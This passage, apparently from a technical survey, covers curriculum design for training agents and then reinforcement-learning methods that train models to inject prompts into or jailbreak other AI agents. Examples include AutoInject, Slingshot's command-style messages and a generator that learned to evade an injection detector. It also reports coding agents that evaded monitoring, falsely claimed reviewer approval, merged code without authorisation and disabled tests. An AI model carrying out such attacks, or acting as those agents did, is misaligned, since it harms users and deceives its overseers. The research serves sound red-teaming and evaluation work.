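Learnability is very low for tasks that the agent rarely fails, even if those failures are serious. If the office agent deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 attempts at a task, its success rate p is 0.9999 and the learnability is about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times lower than for a task it fails half the time. Eight attempts would nearly always all succeed, giving an estimated learnability of exactly zero. True regret is just as low, at 0.0001, if the deletion counts as one ordinary failure.

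Shifting the score towards nearly mastered tasks is unlikely to help. Rutherford and colleagues moved the peak of the learnability curve away from a success rate of 50%. A peak at 60% worked best, and a peak at 99% worked poorly. They measured general navigation skill, not rare failures, but the result suggests that an agent learns slowly when trained mainly on tasks it almost always completes.

Accounting for the severity of a failure helps in principle. For tasks without a simple pass or fail, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward. If deleting the folder carries 1,000 times the penalty of an ordinary failure, the variance is about 100, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary task that the agent fails half the time. But the estimate reflects that variance only if the sampled attempts include a deletion, and almost no group of eight would.

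Failures may instead be concentrated in particular situations. Suppose that in one mailbox out of 10,000, the agent deletes the wrong folder half the time. That mailbox has the highest possible learnability, and a few attempts on it would probably reveal the failure, but it is hard to find. A batch of 5,000 random mailboxes has about a 39% chance of including it. If only one mailbox in ten million is like this, the chance falls to 0.05%. Developers can use scores such as learnability to choose which situations to train on, but they need another method to generate those situations first.

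### Regret that no training can remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can mislead when the agent lacks information it needs. The generator can get stuck on cases like the identical T-shaped corridors described earlier, a problem that Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation.

Beukman and colleagues showed how training on high-regret levels can fail, using a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and in others it has to guess. The levels where it has to guess have ten times the reward, so they also have much higher regret. Robust PLR, using exact regret scores, trained almost entirely on those levels. Its agent guessed correctly about one time in 64, which is the best possible rate, but it did badly when the correct lever was visible. Beukman and colleagues' method, which sets aside situations it has already dealt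 with, performed perfectly when the lever was visible and matched robust PLR when it was hidden. In a similar test, a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk scored 257 with their method and −50 with robust PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing regret estimates are inaccurate, which partly hides the problem. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

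Learnability does not reliably avoid the problem either. An agent that guesses at random in the T-shaped corridors succeeds half the time, so the corridors get the maximum learnability of 0.25. In the lever game, a guess succeeds so rarely that learnability is only 0.015, and the method would rarely select the hidden version. The office task, in which the agent cannot tell which user's "old drafts" to delete, is closer to the corridors. If the agent picks at random, the task looks ideal for training, even though the agent cannot learn what the user meant from more training.

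### Repairing the learned generator

By 2022, the best-performing methods selected or edited random levels, while PAIRED seemed sound in theory but had produced poor results. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the problem was learning to generate levels at all or the way PAIRED did it.

One main problem is that a maze generator must make a long series of choices among 169 cells before it receives any reward, while the two agents it is trying to challenge keep changing. It tends to settle too early on a narrow range of designs, and in the maze experiments its mazes became emptier as training went on. The other main problem, which helps explain the easy racetracks described earlier, is that the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. The generator could therefore produce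 regret without making the tracks harder. After five million training steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks.

Mediratta and colleagues tried a fix for each problem. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Behavioural cloning trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, and in one version the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

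| Method | Mean score on Formula One tracks | Test mazes solved, after training with 25 walls |
|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% |
| Entropy bonus only | 498 | 45% |
| Imitation only (better version) | 220 | 18% |
| Both (better version) | 641 | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 64% |

The repaired generator clearly beat robust PLR at racing and came close to it in mazes. This is good evidence that much of PAIRED's poor performance came from training difficulties that developers can fix. But the best combination varied by environment, so a developer would have to find the right settings for each new one. Two-way imitation worked best in racing, and one-way imitation worked best in the 25-wall mazes. The entropy bonus on its own worked best when the number of walls varied from 0 to 60, but it solved only 52% of test mazes, compared with 61% for ACCEL.

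Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned generator with ACCEL's random editing while keeping the two-agent estimate of regret. This combination did worse than ordinary ACCEL, which scores levels by positive value loss, itself a flawed estimate. So the antagonist seems to be a weak point even when the generator is not learned.

### Training language-model agents

These scores carry over to language models fairly directly, because many of their tasks have a clear success or failure. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) treats each question in a training set as a level and favours the questions a model sometimes answers correctly. The paper adapts the method by recalculating learnability at every training step, giving each question a fixed number of attempts, and reusing those attempts for training. Extra attempts are relatively easy to run because developers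 can spread them over many machines and they need less memory than updating the model.

This works when a developer already has a large set of questions. *GenEnv* (2025) instead trains a second model to write tasks. This model receives the most reward when the agent's success rate is close to a chosen target, and both models are updated during training. With a target of one half, it would favour the same tasks as learnability. It would also miss rare failures, as learnability does, because a task that the agent completes 9,999 times in 10,000 is far from the target.

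*SPADE* uses a closer estimate of regret. A language model writes an environment and a hint of a few sentences. The model's reward is the agent's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. A large difference means the task is possible but the agent has not learned to do it unaided. The difference is small when the agent does well both times, because it has mastered the task, or badly both times, probably because the task is too hard or impossible.

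A hint can reveal a skill that both of PAIRED's agents lack. In the earlier archive example, the agent might succeed if a hint explained how to recover a file. But a hint can also make the estimate misleading if it supplies information the agent can't get from the task. Suppose only the hint identifies which user's drafts the office agent should delete. The agent succeeds every time with the hint and half the time without it, so the writer keeps earning a reward of 0.5 even though the agent can't learn anything from the task.

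*Environment Duels* (2026), which also uses hints, tries to prevent this through its instructions to the model that writes the environments. The instructions require that the agent can learn every necessary rule before making an irreversible decision. They also forbid unknowable secrets, bugs, formatting traps and environments that behave differently when the agent has a hint. Beukman and colleagues' method addresses the same problem, but these instructions are meant to keep such tasks from being written.

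### Learned generators or curated random levels?

In mazes and simple robot tasks, selecting from random levels is still the baseline that new methods need to outperform, because it is easier to train than a learned generator and has usually done at least as well. *DiscoGen* (2026), a system that creates machine-learning research tasks, uses Sampling for Learnability as the starting point for its tasks on environment design. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also chooses its levels by learnability. Work on learned generators continues, though. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduced DEGen, a learned generator that outperformed PAIRED in mazes.

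Whether scenarios can be generated at random depends mostly on how often a random draw produces something useful. A random arrangement of walls is usually a valid maze, and a computer can test thousands of them in seconds. Rutherford and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both warn that random generation may fail when the space of environments is vast. Random draws would almost never produce a useful email for the office agent, so a language model has to write the candidates. It remains open whether to train that model on the agent's failures or to prompt it and keep only the candidates that score well.

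## How is a language model trained to make another model misbehave?

A language model can learn to write harmful emails through the same reinforcement learning that trains the target agent reading them. Each token, which is a word or part of a word, counts as one action. The model's episode ends when the email is finished, but it receives its reward only after the target agent has acted. Ethan Perez and colleagues trained language models this way in 2022 to draw offensive replies from a chatbot.

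### One training step

Suppose the generator's goal is to make the office agent delete a contracts folder, while the user has asked only for a summary of unread mail. With GRPO, one training step goes as follows:

1. The generator reads the goal and the context, which here is the user's request and the part of the inbox it may alter.
2. It writes a group of emails, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
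3. The target agent carries out the user's request eight times, each time in a fresh copy of the mailbox containing one of the emails.
4. The judge inspects each mailbox afterwards and gives 1 if the contracts folder is gone and 0 if it is still there.
5. GRPO shifts the generator towards the successful emails, with a limit on how far one update can move the probabilities.

Every token in a successful email gets equal credit for the reward, so the generator needs many emails to learn which phrasing is useful and which is padding.

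The target agent's weights stay fixed during this step, and updating the generator requires no access to the agent's internals. Developers can therefore train a generator against a commercial model that they can only query over the internet, as long as they can tell whether each attack worked.

### What the KL penalty buys

Many training recipes subtract a cost for drifting away from the language model the generator started as:

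objective = average reward − β × KL(generator, starting model)

The KL term is the average, over texts the generator writes, of log(generator's probability of the text / starting model's probability of it). It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every text, and it grows as the generator concentrates on texts that the starting model would rarely write. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes the generator for drifting from the starting model.

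When the reward is 1 or 0, the generator that maximises this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting model's probability of every successful text by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the starting model's emails succeed once in 10,000 attempts, the best possible generator succeeds this often:

| β | Success rate of the best generator |
|---|---|
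| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |

Successful texts keep the proportions they had in the starting model. If the starting model's successes included twice as many polite requests as fake security warnings, the generator's would too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as updating a prior, the starting model, on evidence from the reward. Without the penalty, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), the optimal model would produce only a small set of top-scoring texts. With a yes-or-no reward, one email that always works scores as well as a thousand different ones, so the reward alone does not favor variety.

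The penalty also slows the search for attacks. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that even β = 0.01 noticeably lowered their generator's rewards, so they removed the penalty. The attacks stayed readable, probably because the generator started as a fluent language model, but it needed a strict output format to stop it producing endless or garbled text. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty too.

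### A reward that almost never comes

If one attack in 10,000 succeeds, almost every group of eight attacks contains only failures, which give the generator nothing to learn from. A developer training a model on mathematics can start with easier problems, but the target agent and its defences largely determine how difficult an attack is.

A rare success can also hinder training. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, describe how a generator starts repeating the wording of its first few successes. Its attempts become more alike, which makes it less likely to find anything else that works, until every attempt in a group is nearly the same and learning stops. The KL penalty includes a term that favours variety, but they found it too weak to prevent this.

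A generator with four billion parameters was trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. With ordinary GRPO, its attacks worked 5% of the time, averaged over 13 sets of text tasks. The training was then changed in two ways. The first change added a bonus for varied output, which applied only when variety fell below a set level and was larger when successes were rare. The second gave rare successes up to five times their usual weight in the update, because a success reveals a specific weakness while a failure shows only that one wording did not work.

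| Training method | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Variety bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

Increasing variety mattered most because giving successes extra weight doesn't help a generator that has stopped finding them. But neither change produces a learning signal while every attempt still fails.

### AutoInject: comparing failures with each other

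Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, get a signal from failed attacks by asking which one came closer to working. Their system, AutoInject, keeps the best attack found so far. A second language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads the goal, the context, the best attack and a new candidate. It reasons in writing about which of the two is more likely to succeed, then answers 1 for the candidate or 0 for the current best. AutoInject uses the probability that the model assigned to answering 1, which gives a score anywhere between 0 and 1:

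reward = 0.7 × (attack succeeded) + 0.3 × (user's task completed) + γ × (comparison score)

The weight γ starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 by halfway through the query budget, so that real successes count for more once they appear.

Suppose all eight emails to the office agent fail, and the agent completes the user's summary every time. With a yes-or-no reward, the generator learns nothing. If the comparison scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, the last email gets an advantage of about 2.4 and the first about −1.1. With a yes-or-no reward, a single real success among eight would get about 2.6, so the comparison reinforces the best failed email almost as strongly.

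GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so slight differences in score would change the generator as much as large ones. Until attacks start to work, the generator is therefore learning to produce attacks that GPT-4o-mini rates as likely to work, which may not be the ones that work on the target.

AutoInject's generator is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It adds at most 30 tokens to the end of a fixed, human-written message, which is worded as if it came from the user and states the attacker's request. Training restarts for each combination of user task and attacker goal. It stops after 260 queries to the target, or earlier if an attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task. AutoInject is therefore closer to a search that learns as it goes than to a generator that developers train once and reuse.

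Chen and colleagues tested it in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and Slack messages. The results below cover 949 combinations of user task and attacker goal, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested on 144 banking combinations with an additional commercial filter in place.

| Target model | Best human-written template | Random edits, same scoring | AutoInject |
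|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The templates are a weak comparison because they are fixed texts, while AutoInject can revise its attack many times. The random search is a fairer comparison because it used the same reward and query budget, but replaced 30% of the best attack's tokens at random each time. AutoInject beat it by only three points on GPT-4.1-nano, but by 24 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it more than doubled the success rate on GPT-5-nano.

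The comparison score also helped most where successes were rare. On the banking tasks, removing it cut the success rate from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against the easier GPT-4.1-nano. Keeping the score but never updating the generator cut the rate against GPT-5-nano even more, to 19.4%.

On the 32 hardest combinations, AutoInject succeeded seven times against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger version of the defended model, while the best template succeeded once. The sample is too small to estimate success rates precisely, but it shows that a model that resists known templates can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

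Chen and colleagues also report that GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80.4% without one. They attribute the increase to rewarding attacks that leave the user's task intact. The scoring probably also contributes, because a task can count as completed if the agent completes it in any of many attempts.

Some attacks also worked on cases other than the ones they were generated for. One suffix, made largely of nonsense words, succeeded on 70 of the 949 combinations when reused against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its wording may have come from examples in the generator's instructions, so it is unclear how much of it the generator discovered.

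### Slingshot: learning from a cold start

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a single generator, Slingshot, on many tasks and tested it on others. Slingshot has no tools, but it talks to a target agent that has them and tries to get it to do something it would normally refuse, such as sending out someone's private records. The attack comes entirely through the conversation, with no text planted in the emails or files.

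Training began from a cold start, with no examples of successful attacks. The generator was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters, and its target was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. To make early successes more likely, Nellessen and Kachman ran the untrained model 100 times on each candidate task and selected 70 tasks on which it succeeded 6–20% of the time and most failures were refusals. This resembles choosing levels by learnability, and it also excludes tasks that the target fails because it cannot use its tools properly.

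They also split training equally between two versions of the target, one with instructions to be vigilant about security and one without. Wen and colleagues had found a similar mixture useful, because tricks learned on an easy target sometimes worked on a hard one.

The reward combined a check of the outcome with a language model's opinion:

reward = (success + coherence) × penalties

The attacker's reward is the sum of a success score, which is 1 or 0, and a coherence score from 0 to 1, which a judge model gives the attacker's strategy whether or not the attack works. The sum is halved if the target refuses, multiplied by 0.4 if the target ends the conversation, and cut by at least 80% if the attack is gibberish. An attack with a coherence score of 0.8 therefore receives a reward of 1.8 if it works and 0.4 if the target refuses.

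The test used 41 held-out tasks on which the untrained model had succeeded at most 6% of the time.

| Result on held-out tasks | Untrained model, prompted to attack | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Solved within ten attempts | 15.0% | 80.4% |
| Attempts that met a refusal | 66.8% | 10.0% |
| Expected attempts to first success, on solved tasks | 52.3 | 1.3 |

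Training took about 156 GPU-hours, which is small for language-model training. The last row leaves out tasks that a model never solved. If every task had a 67% chance of success, ten attempts would almost always be enough, yet about a fifth of tasks remained unsolved after ten. Slingshot therefore seems to solve most tasks almost immediately and make little progress on the rest.

Some held-out tasks may also closely resemble the training tasks, because Nellessen and Kachman produced their 575 candidate tasks by rewording a smaller set and swapping details such as file names. The result is strong evidence that a small model can learn to attack a larger one without examples, but weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of task.

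### Commands instead of persuasion

Slingshot learned to write short messages that read like system instructions, demanding exact execution and leaving no room for discussion. Nellessen and Kachman, who had expected it to learn elaborate social engineering, call this "imperative overloading" and suggest that it shifts the target from conversing to carrying out commands.

Allowing the generator three messages instead of one raised its peak success rate only slightly, from 73.1% to 77.4%. The single-message generator could write up to 1,024 tokens but ended up writing about 70. Without the gibberish penalty, it often used all 1,024, mostly by repeating its demands.

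These results come from training against one model, so they do not show that persuasion is useless in general. Nellessen and Kachman also tried the single-message generator on other models without further training, and its results varied widely. They also tested the untrained model with a neutral prompt that stated the goal but gave no advice on how to attack.

| Target model | Untrained, neutral prompt | Untrained, attack prompt | Slingshot |
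|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 20.0% | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Slingshot achieved 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a neutral prompt already achieved 40.7%. The tasks were hard for the Qwen model used in training, and Gemini was much more willing to do them. The result on DeepSeek V3.1 is better evidence of transfer, because Slingshot more than doubled the neutral prompt's score. The command style made GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku refuse almost every time, so a developer who used only this generator would learn almost nothing about how those two models fail.

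### AdvAgent: starting from recorded successes

Another way to avoid a sparse reward is to collect some successful attacks before training. *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) did this against SeeAct, a web agent that reads a page's code and a screenshot. Its generator writes text for parts of the code that do not appear on screen, to change one detail of the agent's next action. For example, an agent asked to buy shares in one company buys shares in another.

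They first prompted GPT-4 to write ten attacks for each task, ran them all against the agent and recorded which ones worked. Training then had two stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning taught a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to imitate the successful attacks.
2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of one successful and one failed attack. DPO raises the probability of the success relative to the failure, measured against the model from the first stage. A constant controls how far the generator may drift from that model, much as β does in the KL penalty.

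Failed attacks are useful in the second stage because small changes in wording can decide whether an attack succeeds. In one pair, changing a single pronoun turned a failure into a success. A generator trained only to imitate successful attacks would not learn which differences matter.

On 200 test tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking, AdvAgent succeeded 97.5% of the time when SeeAct ran on GPT-4V and 99.8% when it ran on Gemini 1.5. The best of the three earlier methods reached 64.3% on GPT-4V and 28.0% on Gemini 1.5. With only the first stage of training, AdvAgent's success rate on GPT-4V was 69.5%, so learning from failures added 28 points.

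In these figures, an attack counts as successful only if the agent's action at one chosen step exactly matches the one the attacker intended. The target models date from 2023 and 2024. Attacks that had worked on GPT-4V succeeded only 18.0% of the time on Gemini 1.5. Moving the text from after the page element it targeted to before it cut the success rate of previously working attacks to 71.0% overall and 26.0% on finance sites.

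The method also needs a prompted model to succeed some of the time, because otherwise the generator has no successful attacks to imitate in the first stage. Xu and colleagues collected the outcomes in advance, so their generator never learned from running its own new attacks. The generators in AutoInject and Slingshot did learn this way, so they could build on tricks that no earlier model had tried.

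### What the generator can see of its target

Each run gives the generator at most one yes-or-no result, whether the attack succeeded. If a malicious email fails to make the office agent delete a folder, the agent may never have opened the email, may have recognised the attack, or may have tried to comply but chosen the wrong folder. Each case calls for a different revision to the email, but the generator cannot distinguish them if its only feedback is that the target folder was not deleted.

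| Generator | Information about the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| AdvAgent | Recorded successes and failures |
| AutoInject | Whether the attack worked and, where available, whether the user's task was completed |
| Slingshot | The target's replies and shortened tool outputs |
| GPT-Red | The target's replies and, in one test, its tool calls |
| OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser | The target's full reasoning and actions, from a simulator |

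While it is still reasoning, the Atlas attacker can propose an injection, have a simulator run the target agent on it, and read the target's full reasoning and actions. It can repeat this several times before submitting a final attack. OpenAI argues that this feedback is more informative than a pass or fail and gives its attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the target's private reasoning. OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates how much access to that reasoning helps.

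How much access the attacker should get depends on what the developer wants to learn. Full access should help find as many failures as possible before release. But it gives a poor estimate of the risk from outsiders, who might succeed much less often than an attacker that can read the agent's private reasoning. AutoInject's limited access is closer to that of someone who sends a malicious email and never sees the agent's reply. Even AutoInject assumes that the attacker can tell whether the attack worked, and its reward for completing the user's task requires information that a real attacker would often lack.

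### Why checkable tool calls make a better reward

When the target agent uses tools, a program can often determine whether an attack worked. AgentDojo checks whether the simulated environment has changed in the way the attacker wanted. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with the right details, such as the recipient and amount of a bank transfer. The check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, and persuasive wording does not affect it.

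When a language model judges text, the generator can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a related problem, using GPT-4o-mini to detect injected text. It flagged 85% of their generator's attacks. After they rewarded the generator for avoiding detection, the detector flagged none, and 97% of the attacks still worked. Similarly, when a judge decides success from a chatbot's reply, the reported success rate could rise because the generator has learned to fool the judge, even though the target behaves no worse than before.

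Slingshot and AutoInject both use a language model's judgments to guide early learning, but they also check the real outcome. Slingshot reached 58.5% without the judge model's coherence score and 67.0% with it, so most of its success did not depend on the judge. But the score creates a loophole. A failed attack with a perfect coherence score earns 1 if the target neither refuses nor ends the conversation, the same as a successful attack with a coherence score of zero.

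A program can check only for the harm that the developer specified. If the email makes the office agent delete the tax folder instead of the contracts folder, a check on the contracts folder gives the generator no reward, even though the agent failed badly. When the harm is in the text itself, such as dangerous advice, there may be no tool call to check, so the developer still needs a person or a model to judge it.

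## Can a generator find unsafe behaviour without playing an attacker?

Even without an attacker, an office agent can delete the wrong folder after an ordinary request, and a coding agent can game a test. A generator can search for these failures too, but it needs a different reward, because the easiest way to get bad behaviour from a model is to ask for it. If the generator gets a reward of 1 whenever the contracts folder disappears, it will learn to request the deletion, which is not a valid failure because the agent did what it was asked.

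One remedy is to penalise the generator for openly requesting unsafe behaviour. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter model to measure how explicitly a query asks for bad behaviour and includes that score in the reward. The judge in *BLOOM-WILT*, a system that prompts one model to hold test conversations with another, gives a lower score when the testing model directly instructs the target to misbehave.

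An innocent-looking prompt is of little use if the failure depends on an exact wording that no real user would type. Rahn and colleagues therefore train their generator to describe whole categories of query, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. A second model writes many queries that fit the description, the target answers them, and a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks a rule of conduct. The generator's reward combines the scores across the category, so a single phrasing that happens to trigger a failure adds little. In one case, questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

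Across seven models and 12 rules, this search found more damaging categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. But another method, which had no trained generator and repeatedly asked a language model what the most damaging queries so far had in common, usually found such categories faster. These results support searching over random sampling more clearly than they support training the generator.

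### Training an investigator to work backwards

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, call their generator an investigator model. Several of them work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that builds tools for examining AI systems. The investigator receives a behaviour and writes a single prompt meant to bring it out. Finding a prompt that leads to a given reply is hard, but getting a reply to a given prompt is easy, and the training makes use of this:

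1. Run the target model on a large set of existing prompts and record its replies. Then fine-tune the investigator on the reversed pairs, so that it learns to predict the prompt from the reply.
2. Give the investigator replies of the kind being sought and let it write several prompts for each. Use DPO to favour the prompts that make the target more likely to give that reply.
3. Repeat the second step, lowering the reward for prompts that the investigators from earlier rounds would have written.

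The full objective has three parts:

objective = log(target's probability of the reply) + β₁ × variety − β₂ × unnaturalness

Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts. Unnaturalness is high when the target model, used as a measure of normal text, assigns the prompt a low probability. The third step exists because some investigators that were trained with only the first two steps mostly prompted the target to repeat the desired text.

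The first term is a probability rather than a pass or fail, so a prompt with a one in a thousand chance of producing a reply scores much higher than one with a one in a million chance, although neither would be likely to produce the reply in eight attempts.

Most unsafe behaviour has no single wording, so Li and colleagues also accept a rubric, which pairs a written question about the reply with the answer they are looking for. One model learns to write replies that satisfy the rubric, and a second learns to find prompts that lead to those replies. Training directly on the rubric score worked much less well.

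| Behaviour sought in Llama 3.1 8B | Rubrics | First step only | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting a common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 85.2% |
| Showing a trait from a manual of mental disorders | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.7% |

These are best-of-25 results. The 85.2% is the share of misconceptions for which the investigator found a working prompt. It does not measure how often the model repeats misconceptions to its users. Most of the success came from the first step. The same Llama model also judged its own replies, which matters below.

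### A lower bound on a rare behaviour

Transluce's next project, *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), trained investigators by reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts. Its co-author Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the reward was too sparse for very rare behaviours. The team therefore sampled replies from a separate proposal model that shows the behaviour more readily, and then corrected for the difference. They call the result the propensity bound, or PRBO.

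In its simplest form, every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour. Write p for the probability the target gives a reply and q for the probability the proposal model gives it. Then, for a given prompt:

log(chance of the behaviour) ≥ average over the proposal's replies of (log p − log q)

The chance of the behaviour is at least the average of p/q over the proposal's replies. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so the logarithm of that chance is at least the average of log p − log q. When a judge gives graded scores, the logarithm of the score is added to log p − log q before averaging, and the result is a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected score.

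Suppose a request to tidy the shared drive can lead the office agent to delete the contracts in two ways, each with a probability of 0.1%, so the true chance of deletion is 0.2%. A proposal model that produces each way half the time gives a lower bound of exactly 0.2%, while one that produces the first way 90% of the time gives about 0.14%. If the generator rewrites the request so that both ways become twice as likely, the bound doubles, and the generator gets a useful reward before the agent has deleted anything.

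A high bound is evidence that the behaviour occurs, if the judge is right and there are enough samples, but a low bound is not evidence of safety, because the proposal model may be producing the wrong replies. Calculating p also requires access to the target's probabilities, so the method suits open-weight models.

Transluce applied the method to Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the lab's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours in models, such as encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

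The bound is a less dependable training signal than this suggests. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train investigators on requests that the targets normally refuse. Investigators trained on one behaviour each had meaningful success in only one of 12 combinations of behaviour and target. Training on eight behaviours at once raised success on 39 unseen behaviours to 60% of attempts against one target and 63% against the other. Training directly on the judge's score gave 7% and 56%.

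In the failed runs, the investigator often kept refusing to write the prompts. Training away that refusal beforehand helped in one run out of three, and using larger groups of attempts didn't help in any. A mix of behaviours probably works better because the investigator can learn from the easy ones first. Burzyński and colleagues used a different kind of proposal model from Transluce's, so Transluce's original version may fail less often.

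### From one prompt to a rate in use

PRBO gives the chance of a behaviour for one prompt, but the risk in deployment also depends on how often such prompts arrive. If one request in ten million makes the office agent delete the wrong folder half the time, that request adds only one deletion per 20 million requests on average. Schwettmann says the investigators find situations that bring out a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are, and suggests using real user data or realistic simulated users to find out.

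Other methods estimate the rate itself, and unlike a lower bound, these estimates can be too high. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) fixes an explicit distribution of prompts, then estimates the probability of severe behaviour under it. The estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were run, but the paper does not validate them for much rarer events. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri reduce the number of rollouts by interpolating between a model and a less safe variant of it.

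*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue, is the largest collection of failures from ordinary-looking prompts. It contains over 1,300 patterns of behaviour from six open-weight models, each triggered by a single message. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. Nemotron 3 Ultra recommended self-injury when asked for a ritual to seal a friendship. Chowdhury and colleagues resampled many replies to measure how often each pattern occurred. Some appeared in 1% of replies and others consistently. One of their two search methods used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour. The other generated and tested a large number of prompts, which can be enough to find a failure that happens once in a hundred replies.

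*BLOOM-WILT* searches three-turn conversations and can also change how it samples the target's replies, by mixing the target's probabilities for each next word with those of the same model under instructions to misbehave. When the behaviour sought was encouragement of self-harm by a small Qwen model, this mixing raised the judge's average score from 51% to 99.5%, while having the tester revise its messages raised it only to 66%. Word by word, the replies stayed about as probable under the unmodified model as before. They are useful examples to study, but a developer can't estimate a failure rate from them.

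### Agents that use tools

Some of the best evidence of unsafe behaviour in agents comes from observing their real work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Agents merged code without authorisation, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it, or disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't. At those rates, 150 sessions would contain about three cases of each kind, so a developer could find them without a generator. A generator becomes worthwhile when failures are much rarer or when a developer has to find them before release.

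The trained investigators above all write single messages to chatbots. To test the office agent, an investigator would have to generate a consistent mailbox, folders and permissions as well as a request, and each reward would require running the agent through a whole task. Burzyński and colleagues leave such settings to future work.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with tools. A language model writes the scenarios without learning from the tested agent's failures. People choose a field, a workplace, a role for the agent and a dangerous capability. The model then writes the situation, the tools, the rules and the messages. A program checks that the agent can gather all the information it needs to use the safe tool, and human experts review the results. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each run under six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or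 money.

In every scenario the agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one. In its instructions, it is told that both will complete the task and warned of the harm the forbidden one would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to 12 increasingly insistent messages. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or there are no more messages.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on a measure of how readily a model chooses the forbidden tool under pressure. o4-mini's score rose to 59.3% when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, even though their descriptions and the warnings stayed the same. This strongly suggests that o4-mini was reacting more to the names than to the consequences.

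Like any fixed test set, the benchmark makes models easy to compare, but it exposes a weakness specific to one model only if the pipeline happened to write a scenario for it. Because the safe tool is broken, the scores measure how often an agent breaks a rule when nothing else will finish the job. The agent might break rules far less often when the safe tool works.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measure how each of 12 features of an environment changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. They also guard against circular analysis, in which the same data suggest a hypothesis and then appear to confirm it. This mistake is easy to make with generators, because a scenario chosen for a high failure rate in a few runs will usually have a lower one when rerun.

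### When the intended goal and a proxy part

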